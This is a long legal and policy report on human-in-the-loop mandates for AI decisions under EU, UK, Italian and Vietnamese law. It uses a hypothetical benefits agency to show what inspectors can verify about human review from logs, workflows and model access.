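# Human-in-the-loop mandates for AI decisions and their enforcement without access to the models

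## What is a human-in-the-loop mandate, and what must be checked to enforce one?

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a legal duty to have a person approve, supervise or review decisions that an AI system makes or influences. Legislatures have imposed such duties on decisions to deny health insurance claims, suspend gig workers' accounts, remove posts from online platforms and pay welfare benefits. The usual reasons are that a person may catch errors the machine misses, and that an identifiable person should answer for a decision that takes away someone's money or work.

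Human-in-the-loop mandates often leave vague what the person has to do. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that keeping a human in the loop is European Union law's primary safeguard against the risks of automation, yet it remains unclear whether the person's presence corrects anything or is largely symbolic. In the United States, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen on AI in health insurance would require a human to sign off on the AI's proposed decisions but doesn't specify what that means.

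An inspector enforcing such a law (a regulator, a court's expert or an independent auditor) can find out in an afternoon whether a signature exists. It takes much more work to establish whether the signer looked at the case and could have refused.

### Approval, supervision and complaint

The mandates come in three common forms. Under prior approval, a decision has no effect until a person agrees to it. Arizona's HB 2175, for example, requires a health care provider to independently review a claim, or a request for advance authorization of treatment, before an insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

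Under supervision, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it or override its results. The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires companies that organise paid work through an app or website to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. As interpreted in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the EU AI Act's article on human oversight similarly requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present.

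Under complaint review, a person has to be involved only after someone objects to a decision, so every step before the complaint may be automated. Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires online platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

A single law can use all three, as the Platform Work Directive does. It sets rules on overseers, provides that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being", and gives workers a right to request a review of automated decisions and receive a written reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

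Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare approval to a gate and supervision to a switch. A caseworker is a gate if benefits can't be refused without their approval, and a switch if the refusal goes out at five o'clock unless they stop it. Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for the gate and call the switch "on the loop", but legal usage is looser, and "human-in-the-loop mandate" commonly covers both, along with complaint review.

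Each form of oversight leaves different evidence for inspectors. A gate requires a human act in every case, so there is always something to examine, even if the act was perfunctory. A switch usually leaves no record unless someone intervenes. Baum and Laux point out that watching and deliberately not intervening makes no causal difference to the individual output. An attentive supervisor who found no errors can therefore leave the same blank record as one who was asleep. Complaint review leaves a fuller file, but only for people who knew they could complain and did so, so these files are a poor sample of all the decisions.

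No form of human oversight always gives the most protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest control but also the slowest. At high volume, it degrades into rubber-stamping, meaning approval without independent judgment. Supervision is faster but relies on vigilance, which declines over time.

### The benefits agency and its supply chain

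In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency sends 1,200 claims a day to a model it rents over the internet from a foreign developer, and the model recommends paying or refusing each one. The agency's published policy is that a human reviews every claim, and it employs four reviewers. Each reviewer therefore has 300 claims a day. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that allows 90 seconds per claim, assuming no breaks, phone calls or difficult cases.

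Real agencies make similar promises, but these aren't evidence of how staff handle claims in practice. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for closer review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that the US Department of Veterans Affairs has given a similar assurance about its claims processors, and that Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees report incorrect information from the claims technology.

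Five parties stand in the chain, and each usually holds a different part of the evidence.

| Party | In the example | Evidence it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the EU AI Act's "provider") | The foreign company that built the model | The model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its outputs), training data, records of each change to the model |
| Deployer | The agency | Claim files, what it sent to the model and got back, decision logs, staffing and training records |
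| Reviewer | One of the four caseworkers | First-hand knowledge of what the screen shows, how long a claim gets and what happens to colleagues who disagree |
| Affected person | The claimant | The decision letter, and the facts of their own life to hold against it |
| Inspector | A regulator, court's expert or auditor | At the outset, little beyond complaints and public documents |

The decision log will come up often. It is the record of what the system produced, what the reviewer saw and did, and when.

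In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) examine how this division affects an investigation. In their scenario, a financial firm's rented AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs with the instructions it gave the assistant and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The developer can look inside, so it can test whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs at first and must infer the cause by probing the system or building a substitute for it, so its conclusion is much less certain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standardized way for an outsider to get more from the developer.

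Their investigators want to know why a system misbehaved. Someone enforcing a human-review duty has the partly different question of what the people around the system did. The deployer is better placed than the developer to answer it, since the foreign company knows nothing about the agency's rotas. But *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) seems right that no single actor sees the whole, and legal powers tend to be divided in the same way. The Platform Work Directive, for example, lets courts and authorities order a platform to disclose relevant evidence "which lies in its control". If the platform rents its model, the weights would ordinarily be in someone else's control.

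### Five claims in one sentence

When the agency states that a human reviewed a claim, it is asserting at least five things:

1. A person acted on the claim.
2. That person had authority to disagree with the system.
3. That person had enough time and the relevant information.
4. That person judged independently.
5. An override, or an order to stop the system, would really have worked.

Any of them can fail while others hold. A log may show a caseworker's name beside fifty approvals in the same second because the software lets a user approve a whole page with one click. The name is genuine, but no person acted on any individual claim. A reviewer may also have authority in the job description but not in practice, if departing from the recommendation requires a page of reasons and a manager's countersignature while agreeing takes one keypress. The Platform Work Directive's protection against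 dismissal makes sense only if formal authority is not enough.

A reviewer can lack time, information, or both. Ninety seconds may be enough to review a claim with one payslip, but not a disputed disability claim. Extra time won't help a reviewer who can see the model's score but not the claimant's documents.

Independent judgment is harder to establish because it concerns how the person arrived at an answer. Reviewers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, but agreement with the model is weak evidence of that bias. If the four reviewers change 1 per cent of the model's recommendations (their override rate), they may be approving nearly everything without scrutiny or carefully checking a very good model. Baum and Laux, writing about a related context, propose a test of whether the person could in principle have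 formed the same judgment by independent means. They note that long exposure to a predictive system can reshape someone's own sense of what a risky case looks like, and that this can persist even when the person overrides the system. Even a conscientious reviewer could therefore be a weak check.

As for the last claim, a reviewer may reject the recommendation only to find that the refusal has already reached the payment system and nobody is processing corrections. The agency may also have a way to stop the model altogether but be unable to use it in practice, because it no longer has staff who can assess 1,200 claims by hand. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people need both the understanding to see when intervention is needed and the control to carry it out. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it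 makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Statutory definitions tend to cover only some of these claims. A bill in the New York State Senate barred state agencies from using automated systems in delivering public assistance without "continued and operational meaningful human review". A version of the bill on LegiPlex, a legislation database, defined such review as the work of people trained on the system who understand its risks and shortcomings and have authority to alter the decision. That covers authority and part of what a reviewer needs to know, but not time, the case file or independence. The benefits agency could arguably have satisfied it with four well-trained reviewers spending 90 seconds on each claim, unless a court had read more into "operational". No court had the chance to interpret the requirement. The Manhattan Institute's *New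 York's LOADinG Act* recounts that the legislature repealed it in February 2025, restored part of it that December and repealed it again in February 2026, before it had bound any agency.

The list need not stop at five. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) notes that oversight duties could be subdivided endlessly, down to the maximum length of a shift. It also describes another approach, in which overseers work with the system for a set period and are tested on whether they notice and correct bad outputs. Such a trial measures the result of review directly but shows less about why review failed. An inspector who wants the agency to fix a problem needs to know whether it lies in staffing, the software or the reviewers' habits.

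### What an inspector may be able to see

How many of the five claims an inspector can test depends on access, and four levels are worth keeping apart.

An inspector who has only documents and logs reads the policies, contracts, training records and decision logs that the deployer hands over. Writers on AI auditing call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as additional information about a system's development and deployment.

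An inspector with access to the deployer's workflow can watch reviewers work and try the override on a test claim. The inspector can also plant a claim with a known wrong recommendation and see whether anyone catches the error. None of this requires the developer's help if the agency can set up these tests in its own software.

With black-box access, an inspector can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. For example, they could submit the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's age. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun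 add that developers may update a model silently, so an inspector in March may not be testing the model that refused a claim in January.

White-box access is the ability to inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an output). It typically doesn't include access to the training data. Outsiders seldom get white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to the most advanced models as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion.

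This literature also uses the term "grey-box" access, with two meanings that are very different for human review. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for a deployer's access to logs and configuration but not weights, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* uses it for a partial view of the model's internals.

White-box access includes black-box access, but the four levels as a whole are not cumulative. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats documents and logs as separate from access to the model, and this separation is essential for a human-review duty. An inspector who had every weight in the foreign developer's model would still not know whether a caseworker had opened the claimant's file. The agency's complete records might show this and still leave the inspector unable to say whether a careful person should have rejected the recommendation on the screen. The central question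 is which of the five claims an inspector can establish from records, workflows and tests of the reviewers, and which require access to the model.

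## What do European and British rules require the human to be able to do?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the most detailed list of what an overseer must be able to do. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category the Act defines largely by use. AI that sorts job applicants, assesses credit or judges who qualifies for public benefits is generally high-risk, so the benefits agency's model would probably be covered if the agency were in the EU. The duty falls first on the developer, which must build and document the system so that the deployer's staff can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, lists five abilities that the overseer must have "as appropriate and proportionate".

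### The five abilities in Article 14

The overseer must understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. If the benefits model handles irregular earnings badly, a caseworker who doesn't know this has no reason to take extra care with a freelance musician's claim. The developer is usually the first to learn of such a weakness because it tested the model, and caseworkers learn of it through the instructions for use and their training. An inspector can read the instructions and question the caseworkers, but needs information about the model itself to check whether the instructions describe its real weaknesses.

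The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, particularly for systems that advise a human decision-maker. This is a modest demand, though, and a developer might argue that a warning in the manual meets it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, see difficulties in enforcing a duty of awareness. They also argue that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At the benefits agency, for example, caseworkers have 90 seconds per claim because the agency hired only four of them, and the foreign developer can't change that.

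The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A caseworker who sees a score of 0.82 might read it as an 82 per cent chance that the claim is invalid, when it could mean that the claim looks riskier than 82 per cent of the others. The difference is large if one claim in fifty is invalid. Even if every invalid claim were in the riskiest 18 per cent, only a ninth of the claims in that group would be invalid. The Act mentions interpretation tools but does not specify which ones a system needs.

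Fourth, the overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Because this applies in every situation, software that greyed out the override button whenever the model's confidence passed 95 per cent would seem to breach the requirement, even if overrides worked on every other claim. Reversal covers outputs that have already taken effect, so it goes further than refusing to follow a recommendation.

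The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A safe state is less obvious for a benefits system than for a factory robot, because freezing every payment could hurt more claimants than the faulty model did. A sensible stop would presumably send new claims to caseworkers and leave existing payments running, which requires a manual process that still works.

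Article 14 requires that people be *enabled* to do these things, so a developer could comply in full even if the caseworkers approved everything unread. Article 14 bears mostly on two of the five claims the agency makes when it states that a human reviewed a case, namely that the reviewer had the relevant information and that an override would have worked.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, under Article 14(5) the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

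This is a gate in the sense used earlier, and the only part of Article 14 that sets a minimum number of people. It is also unusually easy to inspect, because the Act's record-keeping rules require these systems to log who verified each match. An inspector can look for two names and two times. Two confirmations a second apart would suggest that the second person just agreed with the first, but the log would not show whether either person looked carefully at the face.

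The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation.

### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act addresses, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. A deployer whose system makes or helps make decisions about people must tell those people so, and an employer must tell its workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

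Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no ratio of reviewers to cases. It expressly lets the deployer organise its own resources for oversight. An inspector who thought 90 seconds per case was too short would have to argue that the caseworkers lacked "necessary support", or that the agency had ignored something in the developer's instructions. The second argument is easier to win if the instructions give a figure, but a developer that wants to sell its product has little reason to include one.

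The article's record-keeping rule can also leave out what the human reviewer did. Deployers must keep the logs that the AI system generates automatically for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. A rented model's logs may show that it received a claim at 10:14 and recommended refusal. Records of the caseworker's actions, such as whether they opened the bank statements, are often in the agency's own case-handling software, which may not be part of the AI system. The agency could therefore keep everything Article 26 requires and still lack a full decision log. The six-month minimum is also short if a claimant's appeal takes a year.

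Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that this amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The new date for stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, including employment and credit assessment, is 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported. For AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Until those dates, inspectors in the EU have to work mainly with older law.

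### Article 22 and the test of meaningful involvement

The main older rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused benefit or loan would normally qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

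Article 22 doesn't list the abilities a human must have, as Article 14 does. Regulators instead infer them from the word "solely", and they don't treat every human act as enough to take a decision outside the article. In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

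The following year, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), added two practical points, which Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised. Reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agree with it and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. The second point is very useful to an inspector because the organisation is expected to produce evidence of assessment, so the inspector doesn't have to prove what a caseworker was thinking.

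The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a report in September 2025 that identified common flawed assumptions about human oversight and suggested safeguards. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the report isn't legally binding.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber. The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted Article 22 broadly, holding in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

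In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. The draft would also make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the omnibus that delayed the AI Act, and legislators were still negotiating it in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission's draft still applies only to "solely" automated decisions, so it would not settle how much human involvement is enough.

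### Couriers, drivers and Italian employees

The Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 for people who find work through an app. Besides its rules on overseers, account decisions and reviews, it defines automated decision-making systems to include those that *support* decisions as well as those that take them. A delivery company therefore can't avoid the right to review by having a manager confirm each suspension the software proposes.

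The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated systems' decisions affect workers, and to involve workers' representatives. If a review finds that a decision infringed someone's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. So an inspector should be able to find records of evaluations, complaints and corrections without help from the model's developer.

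A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the December 2026 deadline for adopting them has passed. The Commission usually waits some weeks after a deadline before beginning proceedings against late governments, so they face little immediate pressure. The delay matters more to workers, because a courier generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Couriers in countries that haven't legislated can rely only on the GDPR and existing national law.

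Italy's draft rules go beyond app-based work. On 10 June 2026 the Italian government gave preliminary approval to two decrees implementing its national AI law, Law 132/2025. They would bar employers from leaving hiring, dismissal or disciplinary decisions to AI alone. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows this by letting member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. The decrees still had to go through parliamentary review when Erboli (2026) described them in *Italy approves draft AI decrees* on 25 June.

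Erboli explains that under the draft, a person with genuine decision-making authority must take such a decision "or at least" validate it. Validation could mean that a personnel manager reads the whole disciplinary file, or only presses "confirm" on a list of forty names. Requiring "genuine" authority would exclude a junior clerk who isn't allowed to reject a decision, but it wouldn't clearly exclude a senior manager who is allowed to reject decisions but never reviews them.

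### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which turn a ban with exceptions into something closer to permission with safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Article 22A of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) puts the regulators' test into law. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

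If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Under these articles, a British benefits agency could therefore automate a simple income-based refusal fairly freely. To automate the refusal of a disability claim, it would normally need either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis that also meets a substantial public interest test.

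Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a described kind of case does or does not count as having meaningful human involvement. The EU's Article 22 contains no such power. Ministers could declare that approving a page of claims with one click is never meaningful involvement. They could also declare that some minimal form of review is enough, which would leave a court much less room to disagree.

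In the meantime, organisations have only draft guidance. The ICO published its draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. On 13 November, its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on the subject.

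The ICO has evidence that organisations misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. It spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many employers using it were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* describes the key finding as employers not realising that they were doing so. The sample was small and nothing suggests that it was random, but it seems that organisations can fail to give the human a real role through ignorance as well as evasion.

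Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a firmer line in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It said the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, as quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026). The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, draws on engineering to add that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

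The committee's standard comes close to requiring that the person judge independently, which Article 14 addresses only through awareness of automation bias. It is also the hardest standard to verify, and for now it is only a recommendation. The committee called for a dedicated AI Bill and for due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, including developers, which it considers too free to pass liability on to deployers. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government had two months to respond.

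### An official's duty to inquire

British public bodies also have a much older duty, separate from data protection law, to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it correctly. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case in which Lord Diplock set out the test. The education secretary had ordered Tameside council, near Manchester, to carry out a plan for comprehensive schools that its newly elected majority had dropped. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him.

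The duty to make reasonable inquiries arguably applies to decisions made with AI, because an official who adopts a model's recommendation is still the person making the decision in law. Suppose the model recommends refusing a claim because of undeclared income, and the caseworker signs without opening the bank statements. On this argument, the refusal is open to challenge even if the model was right, because the flaw is in how the caseworker reached the decision. The claimant would need evidence of what the caseworker looked at, but not access to the model's weights.

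The agency could reasonably point out that courts generally let a public body decide how much to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable body could have thought it had done enough. Officials also routinely rely on summaries from colleagues, and nobody expects a minister to read every file. The agency could argue that a well-tested model deserves the same trust.

The strength of that reply probably depends on what the agency knew about the model. A colleague's summary usually gives reasons that the official can ask about, but a bare score does not. If the agency had never asked the developer how often the model was wrong, or on which kinds of claim, it would struggle to show that relying on the score was reasonable. The duty might then apply to the decision to rent the model as well as to the caseworker's 90-second review. However, this argument applies an old principle to a new setting,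 and it doesn't help against a private insurer or employer.

### What happens when someone adds a reviewer

An organisation can try to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. Whether this works depends on what triggers each rule.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect of adding someone who signs everything |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The rule appears not to apply unless someone shows that the review was empty |
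| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The same, and the claimant may never be offered the four safeguards |
| AI Act Article 14 | A high-risk system | None |
| Platform Work Directive's right to review | A decision that an automated system took or supported | None |
| Italy's draft decrees | Hiring, dismissal or discipline | The employer may comply on paper if the signer has real authority |
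| Tameside duty | A public official's decision | None, since the signer still has to make reasonable inquiries |

A rubber-stamped decision still counts as solely automated under the regulators' test, so the benefits agency would be breaking the law if it treated its caseworkers' signatures as an exemption from the first two rules. But the agency makes the first judgment about its own review. If it decides that the review is meaningful, it has no duty to tell claimants that they were subject to a solely automated decision. A claimant who gets a letter signed by a caseworker has little reason to suspect that the review was a rubber stamp, and little means of proving it without the decision log.

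Agencies also have an incentive to keep reviews short. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each claim costs far more than one who spends 90 seconds, but until an inspector looks closely, both appear to take the agency outside Article 22. Britain's reform may weaken this incentive for ordinary decisions, because an organisation can now automate them openly if it provides the safeguards. The incentive remains strong for decisions based on health data, because the limits on full automation are tighter.

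Article 14 avoids this problem because it depends on what the system is for. The benefits model remains high-risk however many caseworkers are added, and the warning about automation bias applies especially to systems that only advise people. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in place, so from December 2027 an EU agency would have to comply with both. But Article 14 doesn't cover whether anyone used the abilities it provides. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight, and that organisations should continuously and rigorously assess how effective it is. That seems right, and such an assessment would also give an inspector much better evidence than a training certificate.

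The AI Act has similar weak points. Article 26 bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" the output of a system that identifies people from recorded images, which again leaves unclear how much a human must add. Article 6(3) also lets a developer argue that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. A developer might say this of a model that "organises" claims for a caseworker. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a model that evaluates claimants' finances to recommend who gets paid would almost certainly be doing that.

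## What do national decrees require when the model may be built and hosted abroad?

Vietnam's AI Law, in force since 1 March 2026, starts from the very broad principle that AI "shall not replace human authority and responsibility" (Article 4, in the government portal's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People must keep oversight of all decisions and actions of AI systems and be able to intervene in them. Read literally, this covers a spelling checker as well as a model used in benefits decisions.

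The detailed duties are much narrower, and two later instruments specify most of them. Decree 142/2026, in force since 1 May, sets out the procedures. Decision 33/2026, in force since 15 August, lists 46 kinds of high-risk system.

Vietnamese law also splits what the EU AI Act calls the provider into two roles. The developer builds or trains the model or system. The provider puts a system into use under its own name or brand, whoever built it, and has most of the duties. If the benefits agency were in Vietnam, and a Hanoi software company built the claims tool around the foreign model and sold it under its own brand, the company would be the provider and the agency the deployer. The foreign developer would have few direct duties. If the agency built the tool itself, it would probably be both the provider and the deployer.

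The classification rules make the same distinction. Index.vn explains that they apply to AI systems, and to a model only when it is a component of a particular system. The foreign company can therefore offer its general-purpose model without classifying it, but the Hanoi company must classify the system it built on that model. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* warns startups that adding a model such as Claude or Gemini can change a system's risk level.

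### From classification to inspection

The provider classifies its own system as high, medium or low risk before anyone uses it, and is legally responsible for the accuracy of that classification. A system is high-risk if it matches an entry in Decision 33. Medium-risk systems are mostly those that people could mistake for a human, or whose output they could mistake for human work. A provider that can't determine the risk level can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance.

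For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider then prepares a dossier on its purpose, the people it affects, its main input data and the measures against its risks. The provider generally doesn't have to disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The dossier need only contain information that the provider can lawfully access and control. If the foreign developer never told the Hanoi company how often its model misreads payslips, the company can lawfully omit that error rate.

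High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the requirements in Article 14 of the law. One requirement is that the provider design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene. This is the first required check of human oversight, and it mainly covers design. An assessor could confirm that the claims screen has a working override button, but not whether caseworkers ever press it, because the assessment takes place before the system enters service.

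For most entries on the list, the provider may carry out this assessment itself. Only a few require certification by an outside body, including large-scale biometric identification in certain civil cases and systems that stop benefit payments on suspicion of fraud. The provider publishes the results on a national AI portal, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026).

The provider must also notify the ministry of the system's classification through the portal before the system enters use. The portal issues an identification code and a confirmation automatically, so a code shows that the provider filed a declaration but not that an official read it. Viet An Law gave 30 June as the deadline for organisations with older systems to submit a transition notice through the portal, but Tilleke & Gibbins reported on 5 June that the portal hadn't launched and that the government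 had announced no formal alternative.

Once the system is running, the provider and the deployer both have continuing duties. Article 15 of Decree 142 requires the provider to design and maintain ways for people to monitor the system and intervene, according to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* in the newspaper Lao Dong. The deployer must establish and maintain its own supervision while using the system. Unlike the EU's Article 26, Article 15 doesn't mention the supervisors' competence, training or authority. The benefits agency could point to its four caseworkers as its supervision mechanism, and an inspector would have little basis in Article 15 for objecting that four was too few.

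The authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically, or when they see signs of a violation. They can demand technical files, system logs and training data, and can order reclassification or a temporary suspension. Serious incidents require a separate report, within 72 hours for emergencies and five working days for other incidents. If nobody can reach the provider, the deployer has to report, which is especially useful when the provider is abroad.

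Article 27 of the law gives public bodies further duties. The official who makes a decision remains responsible for reviewing the AI's results. An agency must also write an impact assessment if its system is high-risk or significantly affects human rights, social equality or the public interest. The agency must explain in it how it ensures human oversight, and must publish the assessment, except for secrets and personal data. For the benefits agency, this may be the most revealing document, because anyone could compare its account of human review with the numbers of claims and caseworkers.

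The law prohibits obstructing, disabling or "falsifying" human oversight mechanisms. An agency that added caseworkers' approvals to its records after the payments had stopped would surely breach this. It is less clear that a caseworker who approves claims without reading them has falsified anything, since the mechanism exists and is only working badly.

### How a reviewer takes a system off the list

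About 30 of the 46 entries in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) apply only if the system acts without human review, approval or supervision. For example, a bank's lending system is high-risk if it makes the final decision on loans above a set size "without independent approval by a credit officer". If a credit officer has to approve each loan, the entry does not cover the same model.

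Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that only listed systems carry the heavier duties. By adding the credit officer, the bank would remove the need for a conformity assessment, and a foreign provider would no longer need a contact point in Vietnam. The bank would also escape a rule that makes the deployer of a high-risk system pay for damage even when everyone has followed the regulations. The GDPR's "solely automated" test creates a similar incentive, but with less at stake.

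A government that wants companies to keep people involved can reasonably reward them for it, since a loan system with a careful officer behind it is less dangerous than one without. But this design gives the reward at classification, before anyone has checked the officer's work. Decision 33 repeatedly calls for "independent" approval or verification without defining the word. An inspector could argue that an officer who sees only the model's score, and none of the applicant's documents, isn't independent of the model. A bank would answer that the officer is a separate person with the power to refuse.

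The provider may also have to classify the system based on how another organization will use it. A foreign company might reasonably assume that banks will have credit officers approve loans, but a bank in Da Nang might switch off the approval step to save money. If the change creates new or higher risks, the law requires the bank to work with the provider to reclassify the system. An inspector could discover the change by watching the bank process a few loans, without access to the model.

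Not every entry allows this exception. Systems that score applications for support under Vietnam's ethnic minority policies are listed even when officials make the decisions, provided the officials use the scores as a basis. Systems that mark exams are also listed if their results count officially.

The imaginary benefits agency might not be on the list. The entry on stopping payments for suspected fraud falls under ethnic and religious affairs, and there is no section for welfare in general. The entry also covers only systems with no independent verification step before the payments stop, and the agency would presumably argue that the 90 seconds its caseworkers spend on each claim are such a step. If it isn't on the list, Article 4's principle and the duties on public decision-makers would still apply, but most of the mechanisms for checking compliance would not.

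### What Vietnam can demand from abroad

A foreign provider of any high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs outside certification, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. These rules give inspectors someone they can contact and require to answer. But the model's weights can stay abroad, and a representative who handles paperwork may know very little about how the model works.

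The provider must keep the technical files and logs needed for assessment and inspection, and hand them over in proportion to the inspection's purpose. But the law's ordinary duty to explain a system requires only a functional description. It expressly excludes source code, detailed algorithms and "parameter sets", which would include the weights, so routine supervision does not include white-box access.

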